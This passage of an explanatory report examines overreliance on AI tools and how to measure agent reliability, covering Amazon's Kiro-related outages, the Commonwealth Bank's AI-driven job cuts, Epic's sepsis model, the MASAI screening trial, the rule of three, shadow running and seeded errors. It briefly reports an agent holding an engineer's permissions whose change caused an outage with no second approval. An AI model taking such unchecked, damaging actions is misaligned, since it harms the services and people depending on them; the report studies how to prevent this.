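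Amazon told the newspaper it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true, and a list of incidents involving AI would not refute it. If AI helped with half of all changes, it would be involved in about half of the incidents even if it were no riskier than working by hand. Neither Amazon's reply nor the newspaper's report gives the figures needed to compare AI's share of changes with its share of incidents.

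Trust in Kiro before its reliability was shown seems to have come more from the institution's rules on access than from its staff. The engineer who let Kiro proceed may have trusted it greatly, or may just have been busy. Developers elsewhere skip checks even on tools they doubt. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. It found that 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, yet only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project.

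#### The March briefing

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours, leaving customers unable to complete purchases. The company attributed the failure to an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times then described a briefing note for a meeting about recent failures (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, 2026). The note mentioned a "trend of incidents" and listed AI-assisted changes among their characteristics. One contributing factor it listed was "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established".

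According to the newspaper, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted changes. Citing other press reports, Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, and that Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the retail business.

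Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said the incidents were unrelated to one another, did not involve AWS, and came up at a routine weekly meeting. Only one involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed even this incident to its own systems rather than AI, saying they had allowed a user's error to have too broad an impact. It had since updated its internal guidance, and noted that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

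Amazon's own description of that incident sounds like overreliance. A person acted on wrong advice from an AI, apparently without finding out that the advice came from an old source. Better limits on the damage would have helped regardless of who was to blame, but so would checking the advice.

If the deleted line was accurate, senior managers knew that staff were using AI in ways for which the company had no settled safeguards, but someone may have deleted it because it was wrong. Job cuts are another possible cause of the outages. Engineers had told the Financial Times that the cuts left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. Amazon, which had eliminated 16,000 corporate jobs in January, disputes that this caused more outages.

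#### What happened to the usage scores

By May, some Amazon employees were running AI on trivial tasks to climb Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that ranked people by how many tokens (the units of text that an AI processes) they used. Amazon had said the scores would not count in performance reviews, but some employees suspected managers were watching anyway, according to *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026). One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Amazon closed the leaderboard that month, saying it had achieved its aim of encouraging AI use.

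An employee who gives an agent a pointless task and ignores the result isn't relying on the agent. High usage scores are therefore poor evidence of either overreliance or good work.

In October 2026, Amazon changed its guidance for software engineers. Terkowitz (2026) told them in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that measures such as token use were "deeply flawed" because they were disconnected from what matters, and that it would be better to judge people by long-term outcomes. Terkowitz called it "a finding, not a failing" when an engineer's work doesn't benefit from AI, and said the engineer should therefore document why and tell a manager.

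Amazon has kept its usage measures, though. Terkowitz wrote that they correlate well with the outputs that matter, which might be partly because strong teams adopt new tools sooner. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that managers should compare their heaviest and lightest AI users and ask whether the heaviest produce correspondingly more. The memo also urges everyone to start using AI as soon as possible. It is still part of an adoption programme, but the programme gives staff a respectable way to report where the AI fails.

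### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Managers at the Commonwealth Bank relied too much on an AI when deciding how many people they needed. In July 2025, the bank told its union that it would cut 90 jobs, including 45 that it planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiries line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* (2025). The bot was supposed to handle simple queries. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* reports that the bank said the bot had cut calls by 2,000 a week.

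Staff disagreed. The Finance Sector Union said in *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* that calls were rising and managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

Both sides could have been right about the calls. Suppose customers make 50,000 calls a week and the bot handles 2,000 of them. If demand then grows to 53,000, staff have to answer 51,000, which is 1,000 more than before the bot was introduced. Those calls may also take longer, because the bot handles the easy ones.

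Even without any growth, 2,000 calls seems a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. That is about 44 calls a week for each job, or nine a day, so each call would have to take around 50 minutes to fill a seven-and-a-half-hour day. Some staff may have worked part-time or had other duties, but the employer could have done this calculation before announcing the cuts.

In August, the bank conceded that workloads had increased and that the jobs were not redundant, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). It apologised and let the affected staff choose between staying and taking voluntary redundancy. The bank told People Matters that its original review had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors, and that it was re-examining how it assessed operational data.

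These accounts don't show how often the bot answered customers correctly. It might have handled simple queries very well and still not have saved 45 people's work. Managers may also have wanted to cut costs anyway and found the bot a convenient reason, in which case they may not have trusted it much.

The staff answering the phones were best placed to notice the mistake. Their jobs were at risk, so managers might have discounted their evidence as self-interested. Under pressure from the union, the bank reversed the decision within about a month. If the staff had already left, the bank would have had fewer people to report the problem and answer the calls.

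### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals, as institutions, can also trust a tool before the doctors and nurses who use it have formed a view. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and treating it early saves lives. Epic, which supplies electronic health records, built a model that uses those records to warn staff which patients are at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

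Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model scored the first higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's fact sheet gave a range of 76% to 83%, according to *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2021).

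Part of the gap came from what each side counted. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The researchers also left out scores produced after a clinician had already stepped in. A warning at that point might be correct, but the doctor learns nothing new from it. Epic's figure could therefore be accurate but a bad guide to whether the model would help.

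Wong and colleagues attributed the model's spread to loose federal regulation and to how easily it fitted into Epic's records system, according to Healthcare Innovation. For a hospital that already used Epic, adding the model took less work than testing it would have. Everyday use could not replace testing, because staff notice false alarms more readily than missed cases, as with the invoice agent.

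Results at other hospitals varied so widely that a good result at one was weak evidence of how the model would do at the next. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version found areas under the curve, the technical name for the measure above, from 0.47 to 0.83. At 0.47, the model ranked patients slightly worse than guessing would. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

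Epic released a second version in November 2022. It trains on each hospital's own data and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92, a large improvement over the first version. An Epic spokesperson cited this study to TechTarget in April 2026 in response to a review of Epic's prediction tools that had relied mostly on first-generation models.

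The same study found that the second version still gave many alerts and that only a small share were correct. When few patients have sepsis, even a model that ranks patients well can produce mostly false alarms, as with the invoice agent's fraud flags, and staff may start ignoring the alerts. The study advises hospitals to test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence unnecessary alerts. It also notes that health systems commonly adopt such tools without testing them internally.

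### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) shows how an AI can be tested against existing practice before people rely on it more widely. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for breast scans, and two radiologists normally read each scan. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or one in which an AI helped decide how many radiologists should read the scan.

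The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026). The AI could not clear a woman by itself.

Before the trial, the AI had already been trained and tested on more than 200,000 scans, The ASCO Post reports. The researchers then published interim safety results before the main ones. These showed that the new method cut the number of readings by 44%, which matters because breast radiologists are scarce.

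The most important safety measure took longer because the researchers had to wait for interval cancers to appear. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a scan that appeared clear and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled scan. All the women had completed two years of follow-up by December 2025. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

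| Result | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Under the trial's criterion, the new method would count as no worse if the results ruled out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. The best estimate was a 12% fall, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the method narrowly met the criterion.

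Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*, citing 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial gives good evidence that screening with AI saves a lot of work and isn't much worse on this measure, but it doesn't establish that screening with AI misses fewer cancers.

The rise in the share of cancers found is less likely to be due to chance. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, an increase of 29%. Most of the rise in the share comes from these extra cancers rather than from the slight drop in interval cancers. Finding more cancers is usually good, but some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman.

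The trial measured the AI and the radiologists together, including any complacency that developed while it ran. If radiologists had read low-scoring scans carelessly because they trusted the AI, the cancers they overlooked would have appeared later as interval cancers. Testing only the AI's accuracy would have missed this risk, which is one of the main ones in a rollout. The trial can't rule out that radiologists will become less careful after years of reading low-risk scans alone.

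When Lund University announced the final results, the study's leader, Kristina Lång, said that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening. They had the interim results, so this was much less risky than adopting an untested tool. Lång added that getting started was simple because a region basically only had to connect the software to its existing systems. Easy installation also helped Epic's first model to spread. But a region that chose different software, or a different score for sending scans to a second reader, couldn't assume that it would get the same results as the study.

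### What the cases can show

None of these cases isolates the effect of building trust. Within about a year, Amazon promoted its own tool, set a usage target, gave an agent an engineer's permissions and cut thousands of jobs. To measure the target's effect, the company could have set it for a random selection of teams and compared their incidents with those of other teams. The published accounts of the Commonwealth Bank and Epic contain little about efforts to win over staff. MASAI was randomised, but it varied how radiologists read the scans, not what they were told about the AI.

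The public is also more likely to hear about failures than successes. Suppose 1,000 companies introduce agents and 20 have serious failures. If newspapers cover all 20 failures and only five of the successes, 80% of the rollouts that people read about will be failures, although the true share is 2%.

Amazon may also have had a quiet success. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates faults in the systems behind Kiro. It can read AWS accounts but not change them, so it couldn't delete the environment it was examining. 96.9% of its actions with its tools only read information. Early one Sunday, it posted a diagnosis less than 14 minutes after an alarm, and an engineer then decided what to do. A wrong diagnosis could still waste an engineer's time. When engineers correct the agent, the system stores the correction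 for later investigations.

This account has the opposite bias, because it comes from a member of the team that runs the agent and appears on the website that sells Kiro. Companies have good reasons to publicise agents that work and say little about those that don't, so combining their accounts with newspaper stories wouldn't necessarily produce a balanced sample.

Cases show how something can go wrong better than they show how often it does. The December interruption shows that a missing approval can leave nobody to stop an agent's mistake. But engineers may have let agents make thousands of similar changes without a second approval or any trouble. Those changes caused no outage to investigate, but a company would have to count them to know its failure rate.

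## How much evidence a claim of reliability needs

An agent's measured failure rate is useful only if it is based on enough tasks. Suppose an invoice agent pays the wrong supplier once in every 500 invoices. A pilot of 100 invoices has an 82% chance of including no wrong payments. The manager could then truthfully report a perfect pilot, but the agent would still make about 20 wrong payments in the next 10,000 invoices.

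### The rule of three

To find out what a clean record is worth, we can ask how bad the agent could be and still have a reasonable chance of producing it. If the agent fails on each task with probability *p*, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, its chance of getting through *n* tasks without any failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

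(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an AI system completes *n* tasks without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might assume that their technique was safe. After 300 tasks without a failure, an employer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1%.

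How many clean tasks an employer needs depends on the decision it is making. The table shows how many clean invoices would support dropping the £2 check from the earlier example, assuming the check catches every mistake.

| Cost of a mistake | Error rate below which a £2 check isn't worth making | Clean invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| £60 | 3.3% | 90 |
| £200 | 1% | 300 |
| £2,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
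| £20,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 |

A department that handles 100 invoices a week could collect the evidence for the first row within a week, but would need nearly six years for the last. When mistakes are very expensive, an ordinary pilot can't show that checking is unnecessary.

An employer willing to accept a greater chance of being wrong needs less evidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), which proposes a way to certify AI controllers, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure support a claim, with 90% confidence, that the failure rate is below 5%. At 95% confidence, the same claim would take 59 such runs.

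#### Pilots with some failures

If the agent fails twice in 300 tasks, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 2.1%, the rate at which the chance of two or fewer failures drops to 5%. The observed rate is only 0.67%. To claim a rate below 1%, the employer would need about 630 tasks with no more than two failures.

The number of tasks needed to show that an agent meets a failure limit grows quickly as its true failure rate approaches that limit. An agent that fails 0.9% of the time meets a 1% limit, but showing this would typically take more than 20,000 tasks. An employer might do better to choose a more reliable agent than to keep testing one that barely meets the limit.

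A pilot may also be too small to show whether an agent is reliable enough. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents, therefore allows three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. Suppose an employer requires 85% reliability and the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, or 90%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive because that range includes 85%.

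#### A bound is not an estimate

An agent with 300 clean tasks may well fail much less than 1% of the time. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the upper bound to be conservative can backfire in later calculations, and that it is better to include whatever else we know. For example, if the same version of the agent has handled 50,000 similar invoices at another company, that record should count as evidence. But someone has to judge how similar those invoices were, and the agent's supplier has a reason to exaggerate the similarity.

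*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds together also makes the total too pessimistic. If an employer tests three parts of a process separately, each on 300 tasks without a failure, each part has a bound of 1% and the total is 3%. But all three parts are very unlikely to be as unreliable as their bounds allow. Testing the whole process on 300 tasks would give a bound of 1% if none failed, and would also show whether the parts work together.

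### What a clean record can hide

The rule of three assumes that the pilot tasks are independent, that they represent the agent's future work, and that someone would have noticed any failure. Real pilots often don't meet these assumptions.

#### Similar tasks

Suppose the 300 invoices come from ten suppliers, each of which sends 30 in the same layout. If the agent either reads a layout correctly every time or misreads it every time, the pilot amounts to only ten independent tests. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. In practice, invoices from one supplier will differ somewhat, so the pilot provides more evidence than ten independent tests would, but less than 300 would.

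The same problem arises when one AI checks another. If an agent makes mistakes on 5% of invoices, and a second agent misses 5% of those mistakes, only one invoice in 400 should be wrong. But two agents built on the same model may misread the same handwriting, so the second may miss more than 5%. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently, and cite research in which agents using the same model often failed together.

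#### Easy tasks

Employers may start with routine work because it is safer, but the results then apply only to routine work. Even a random sample can include too few unusual cases to show how reliable the AI is on them. If one invoice in ten is a credit note or part delivery, a sample of 300 invoices with no errors will include about 30 of these. The employer could then claim an error rate below 1% overall, but only below about 10% on the unusual invoices. If the clerks want to stop checking credit notes, they need a sample with more credit notes.

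#### Unnoticed mistakes

An agent's record may show no failures because nobody looked properly. If reviewers notice only 40% of the agent's mistakes, 300 apparently clean invoices support an error rate below 2.5%, rather than the 1% they would support if reviewers caught every mistake. The employer therefore needs to measure how many mistakes its reviewers catch, which it can do by placing known mistakes among the invoices they check.

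#### Mistakes of unequal cost

At £60 a mistake, the invoice agent's 5% error rate costs an average of £3 per payment. The agent in the earlier example, which makes one £20,000 mistake in 2,000 payments, is right 99.95% of the time, but its mistakes cost an average of £10 per payment. Anyone who compared only their accuracy would choose the agent whose mistakes cost more.

Pan and colleagues estimate risk by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, and note that most of an agent's failures may be harmless while a few are catastrophic. For this reason, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave safety violations out of their overall score and report them separately. An employer could likewise count severe mistakes separately and set a much lower limit for them. A pilot of 300 payments with no mistakes would still be consistent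 with a 1% rate of severe mistakes. If each severe mistake cost £20,000, that rate would cost an average of £200 per payment.

#### Choosing the best result

Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an agent on 300 tasks each, and every version has a true failure rate of 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one version will have no failures. If the company picks that version and quotes the rule of three, it will be treating a lucky result as evidence of reliability.

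The simplest solution is to choose a version using one set of tasks and test it on another. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *READY or Not* with rules for when a person should review an agent's work. They choose the cheapest rule that appears to meet a reliability target, freeze it, and test it on cases they haven't used. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) instead corrects for choosing among several rules. It tests all the candidates together, using experts' evaluations of the answers each would have released, and limits the chance of picking one that lets through too many errors.

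#### Updates

Evidence about an agent applies to the version that produced it. Pan and colleagues say that a claim of reliability needs results from the exact configuration in use, including the model, prompts, tools and permissions. When any of these changes, the employer should record the change and retest whatever it might affect. Replacing the documents an agent consults can also affect its reliability. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an obsolete procedure and a technician follows it, although no individual component seems to have failed. The Amazon engineer who followed advice from an outdated wiki had a similar problem.

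Frequent updates to an AI agent can prevent an employer from ever collecting enough evidence that it is reliable. If the agent handles 100 invoices a week and is updated every four weeks, each version handles only 400. Even if a version made no errors, the employer could conclude only that its error rate is below 0.75%.

The employer could ask the supplier to change versions less often, or run a large set of old invoices through each new version before using it. The employer doesn't always have to discard the earlier record completely. A change to the wording of one email probably won't affect how the agent matches invoices, but a new model might affect everything the agent does. A small retest can quickly reveal a major failure, but it can't show that a rare mistake has stayed rare.

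### Average success and consistency

Two agents can have the same average success rate but fail in different ways. Suppose each gets 95% of invoices right, and every supplier sends four similar invoices a month. The first agent always handles 95% of suppliers correctly and always fails on the rest. The second has a 5% chance of failing on any invoice. The first gets all four invoices right for 95% of suppliers, and the second for 81%.

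Both agents make the same number of mistakes, so the more consistent one isn't necessarily better. A clerk can learn which suppliers the consistent agent can't handle and do their invoices by hand, but running it twice would just produce the same mistakes again. Running the other agent twice on each invoice and checking any disagreement would catch many of its mistakes.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently 18 models answered simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 questions in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 86%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Each of the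 five could solve every group given several attempts, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

The researchers chose questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary office work. They also tested models on single questions, without the tools that agents use. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved seeing things in images. An employer should therefore test an agent that reads scanned invoices especially carefully, even if it is excellent with text.

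#### Consistency in agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 customer service tasks for an airline. The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. Each agent tried each task five times. Rabanser's team also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed the format of data.

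The consistency score for each task was (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low in all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents usually coped with broken tools, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded. A clerk who asks the agent to "settle" an invoice might therefore get a different result from one who asks it to "pay" the invoice.

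Rabanser and colleagues found only small overall improvements in reliability over two years. They deliberately defined reliability separately from accuracy, so this finding doesn't show that agents hardly got better at their jobs. An agent whose success rate on every task rose from 10% to 90% would keep the same consistency score, 0.64, but would be far more useful. Someone who runs each invoice through an agent once should care first about how often it is right.

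#### Knowing which answers to check

An employer who knows an agent's consistency and accuracy still can't tell how much work its reviewers will have. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit cases, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question about their care. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the same 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

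The difference comes to 96 extra reviews for every 1,000 cases. The researchers used the agents' stated confidence to decide which cases to send to a person, which works well only if an agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. An employer choosing an agent should therefore test how well its confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that this separation had generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general assistant tasks.

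### Comparing the agent with existing practice

An employer deciding whether to introduce an agent needs to compare the combined performance of the agent and its reviewer with that of the process they would replace, because people make mistakes too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on clinical examinations for British doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. It also cites a study in which 28 people marked computing work using the same guide, and their marks showed almost no agreement.

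Suppose clerks match invoices by hand and get 3% of them wrong, and each invoice costs £5 in clerks' time. The AI agent gets 5% wrong, a check costs £2, and a mistake costs £60.

| Process | Mistakes that get through per 1,000 invoices | Total cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Clerks match by hand | 30 | £6.80 |
| Agent without review | 50 | £3.00 |
| Agent with a reviewer who catches 80% of mistakes | 10 | £2.60 |
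| Agent with a reviewer who catches 20% of mistakes | 40 | £4.40 |

A manager who compared only the agent's 5% error rate with the clerks' 3% would reject a process that could cut mistakes by two-thirds if the reviewer were careful. Assuming a careful reviewer is also risky, because with a careless one the process could increase mistakes. The company would then save money by dropping the review, though it would let more mistakes through.

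A comparison of error rates has to use the same kinds of work and the same definition of a mistake. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* found an 11% rate of diagnostic errors in a department that used an automated system to take patients' histories. Two earlier studies of similar patients had found rates of 13.7% and 20.9%. The system might explain the lower rate, but so might differences between the hospitals or in how researchers judged the diagnoses.

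If the clerks make nine mistakes in 300 invoices and the agent with its reviewer makes three in another 300, the difference could be due to chance. Putting the same invoices through both processes makes the comparison fairer, because neither can get an easier batch.

#### When an aid is worse than none

Some aids are so unreliable that people would do better without them. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review put the threshold at roughly 70% to 75% reliability. Below this level, people can do worse by continuing to depend on an aid they should ignore, as *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* explains. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiment, students sorted shapes more slowly with an aid that was right half the time than with no aid.

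The threshold is only a rough estimate. In *Separation Management*, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) used a different method to analyse 12 studies for the US aviation regulator, and put it at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 72%. People in the studies that Wickens and Dixon reviewed could also see all the information the aid used, and knew the aid was imperfect. A clerk who sees only an agent's final message has less chance of correcting it.

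Reliability figures also depend on which cases count. Rein and colleagues examined software that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. It passed their threshold if they counted all the cases where it had correctly given no warning, and failed if they counted none of them. Suppose such a system checks 1,000 pairs of aircraft, ten of which are on course to come too close. It warns about five of these and gives 20 false alarms. It classifies 97.5% of all pairs correctly, but only five of its 25 warnings are correct, and it misses five of the ten dangerous pairs.

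A system can also pass the threshold and still be far from safe to leave unchecked. The invoice agent, at 95%, is well above the threshold but still needs checking. Adding a person does not always improve on the machine's performance, either. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people working with an aid under time pressure did worse than the aid alone would have, much as Almog's workers did.

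### Shadow running

In shadow running, an AI does real tasks but nobody acts on its output, so that the employer can first compare that output with the results of the existing process. Hospitals also call this a silent trial or silent deployment.

1. The employer decides what counts as a mistake, which mistakes are severe, and how many invoices it needs. It then fixes the version of the agent.

2. The agent receives the same invoices as the clerks, at the same time and with the same missing information. It records the payments it would make but has no permission to make them.

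3. The clerks work as usual and can't see the agent's answers. Otherwise they might copy its mistakes, or check their own work more carefully than normal.

4. Someone compares the two sets of answers and investigates every disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer came from the agent. They also investigate a random sample of agreements, since the agent and the clerk may both be wrong.

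5. The employer breaks down the results by type of invoice and by month, and records delays and cases the agent couldn't handle.

6. If the employer changes the agent to fix a problem, it tests the new version on fresh invoices.

Investigating disagreements between AI and staff is important because the staff may be wrong. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which AI and hospital staff extracted information about the quality of care. When the two disagreed, the staff were wrong nearly half the time. An employer that treated its staff's answers as correct could greatly underestimate a good agent's reliability.

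Checking the agent's work against the clerks' needn't be overwhelming. If the agent gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong and the clerks get 30 wrong, they will disagree on at most 80. Investigating those and 100 of the agreements means studying at most 180 invoices closely. The delay is usually the bigger drawback, because the clerks still have to process every invoice by hand during the comparison.

Shadow running can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its area under the curve was 0.90 in development but fell to 0.50 on new patients, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets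 of patients. Because clinicians hadn't seen its predictions, the early failure couldn't affect anyone's treatment.

A longer run also captures more of the variation in the work. Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, silently tested a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the test covered 1,052 admissions over six months, and gives results for each month. An accounts department could similarly run a test through the end of the financial year, when unusual invoices might be more common.

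Even medicine has no standard method for shadow testing, which hospitals call silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that a review led by Adelaide researchers found huge variation in how hospitals ran these trials and what they measured. Two employers that both say they have shadow-tested an agent may therefore have very different evidence.

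Agents are harder to test silently than models that make a single prediction. If the invoice agent wants to email a supplier about a missing order number, a shadow run can record the email but can't show how the supplier would reply or what the agent would do next. Chatrath and colleagues note that replaying old records isn't enough when a person's intervention would change what an agent does next. The employer would have to simulate the later steps, or try them on a small scale with close supervision.

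Shadow running also can't show how people will behave once they see the agent's answers. The clerks still match every invoice by hand during the shadow run, so they have no chance to become complacent. After launch, the agent could make the same number of mistakes as before, but many more could reach suppliers than the employer expected if the clerks have stopped looking for them.

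## How to measure reliance and keep reviewers alert

An employer can find out whether its clerks have stopped looking for an agent's mistakes, but not from the figures that adoption programmes usually collect. Suppose clerks used to approve 90% of an invoice agent's matches and now approve 96%. This could mean that the agent's accuracy has risen from 90% to 96% and the clerks still catch every mistake, or that its accuracy is still 90% and the clerks now miss 60% of its mistakes.

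Usage counts have the same flaw. They rise when staff give more work to an agent that has improved, but also when staff get through more work because they no longer check the agent. Trust scores are also ambiguous. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose vehicles for simulated missions with the help of an automated adviser. People whose adviser was 90% reliable trusted it more and made faster, more accurate decisions than people whose adviser was 65% reliable, but they were also more likely to accept wrong advice.

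People can trust an automated aid more without performing better with it. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (2021), Knocton, Hunter and colleagues asked 70 people to look for mines in sonar images with an automated aid. Those who knew how often the aid gave false alarms trusted it more, but they were no better at finding mines.

### Two error rates

To tell good reliance from bad, an employer has to compare people's decisions with the correct answers. This gives two error rates. Overreliance is the share of the agent's wrong outputs that people accept, and underreliance is the share of its correct outputs that they reject.

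Suppose two clerks each review the same 100 difficult invoices, of which the agent has matched 80 correctly.

| | Careful clerk | Careless clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Right matches accepted | 76 | 64 |
| Right matches rejected | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong matches accepted | 4 | 16 |
| Wrong matches rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong output accepted (overreliance) | 20% | 80% |
| Right output rejected (underreliance) | 5% | 20% |

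A manager who saw only the approval rates could not tell which of the two clerks was careless. The careless clerk would have done just as well by approving 80% of the invoices at random. The manager needs both error rates, because a clerk could avoid accepting any wrong matches by rejecting everything.

One way to measure these rates is to have an expert redo a random sample of the reviewed work. This works well for rejected invoices, since there are usually few of them, but it is slow for approved ones. If 1.5% of approved invoices are wrong, the expert has to redo about 67 to find each mistake the clerks missed.

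### Seeded errors

A quicker method is to put known mistakes, called seeded errors, into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. Airport screeners search X-rays of passengers' bags for weapons, but they almost never see a real bomb, and people are more likely to overlook things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use a well-established version of this method called threat image projection, which adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of 1% to 4% of bags.

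When airport screeners suspect a threat, they press a button and learn immediately whether it was a projected image (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). If they miss a projected image, a message tells them so (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The principle is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace it to a 1964 discussion of radar operators and industrial inspectors.

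An accounts department could adapt the method as follows.

1. The employer collects mistakes that the agent has really made, for instance during shadow running. It includes severe and unusual ones.

2. It places copies of these mistakes at random in a small share of the clerks' work and keeps a list that the clerks can't see. The clerks know about the seeding but not which invoices it affects.

3. Software blocks payment of every seeded invoice, whatever the clerk decides.

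4. The clerk reviews the invoices as usual. After each decision on a seeded one, a message reveals the mistake. If the employer altered a real invoice, the clerk then reviews the original, just as a screener has to look at the bag again without the projected weapon.

5. The employer calculates the share of seeded errors that the clerks caught, broken down by type of mistake and time of day.

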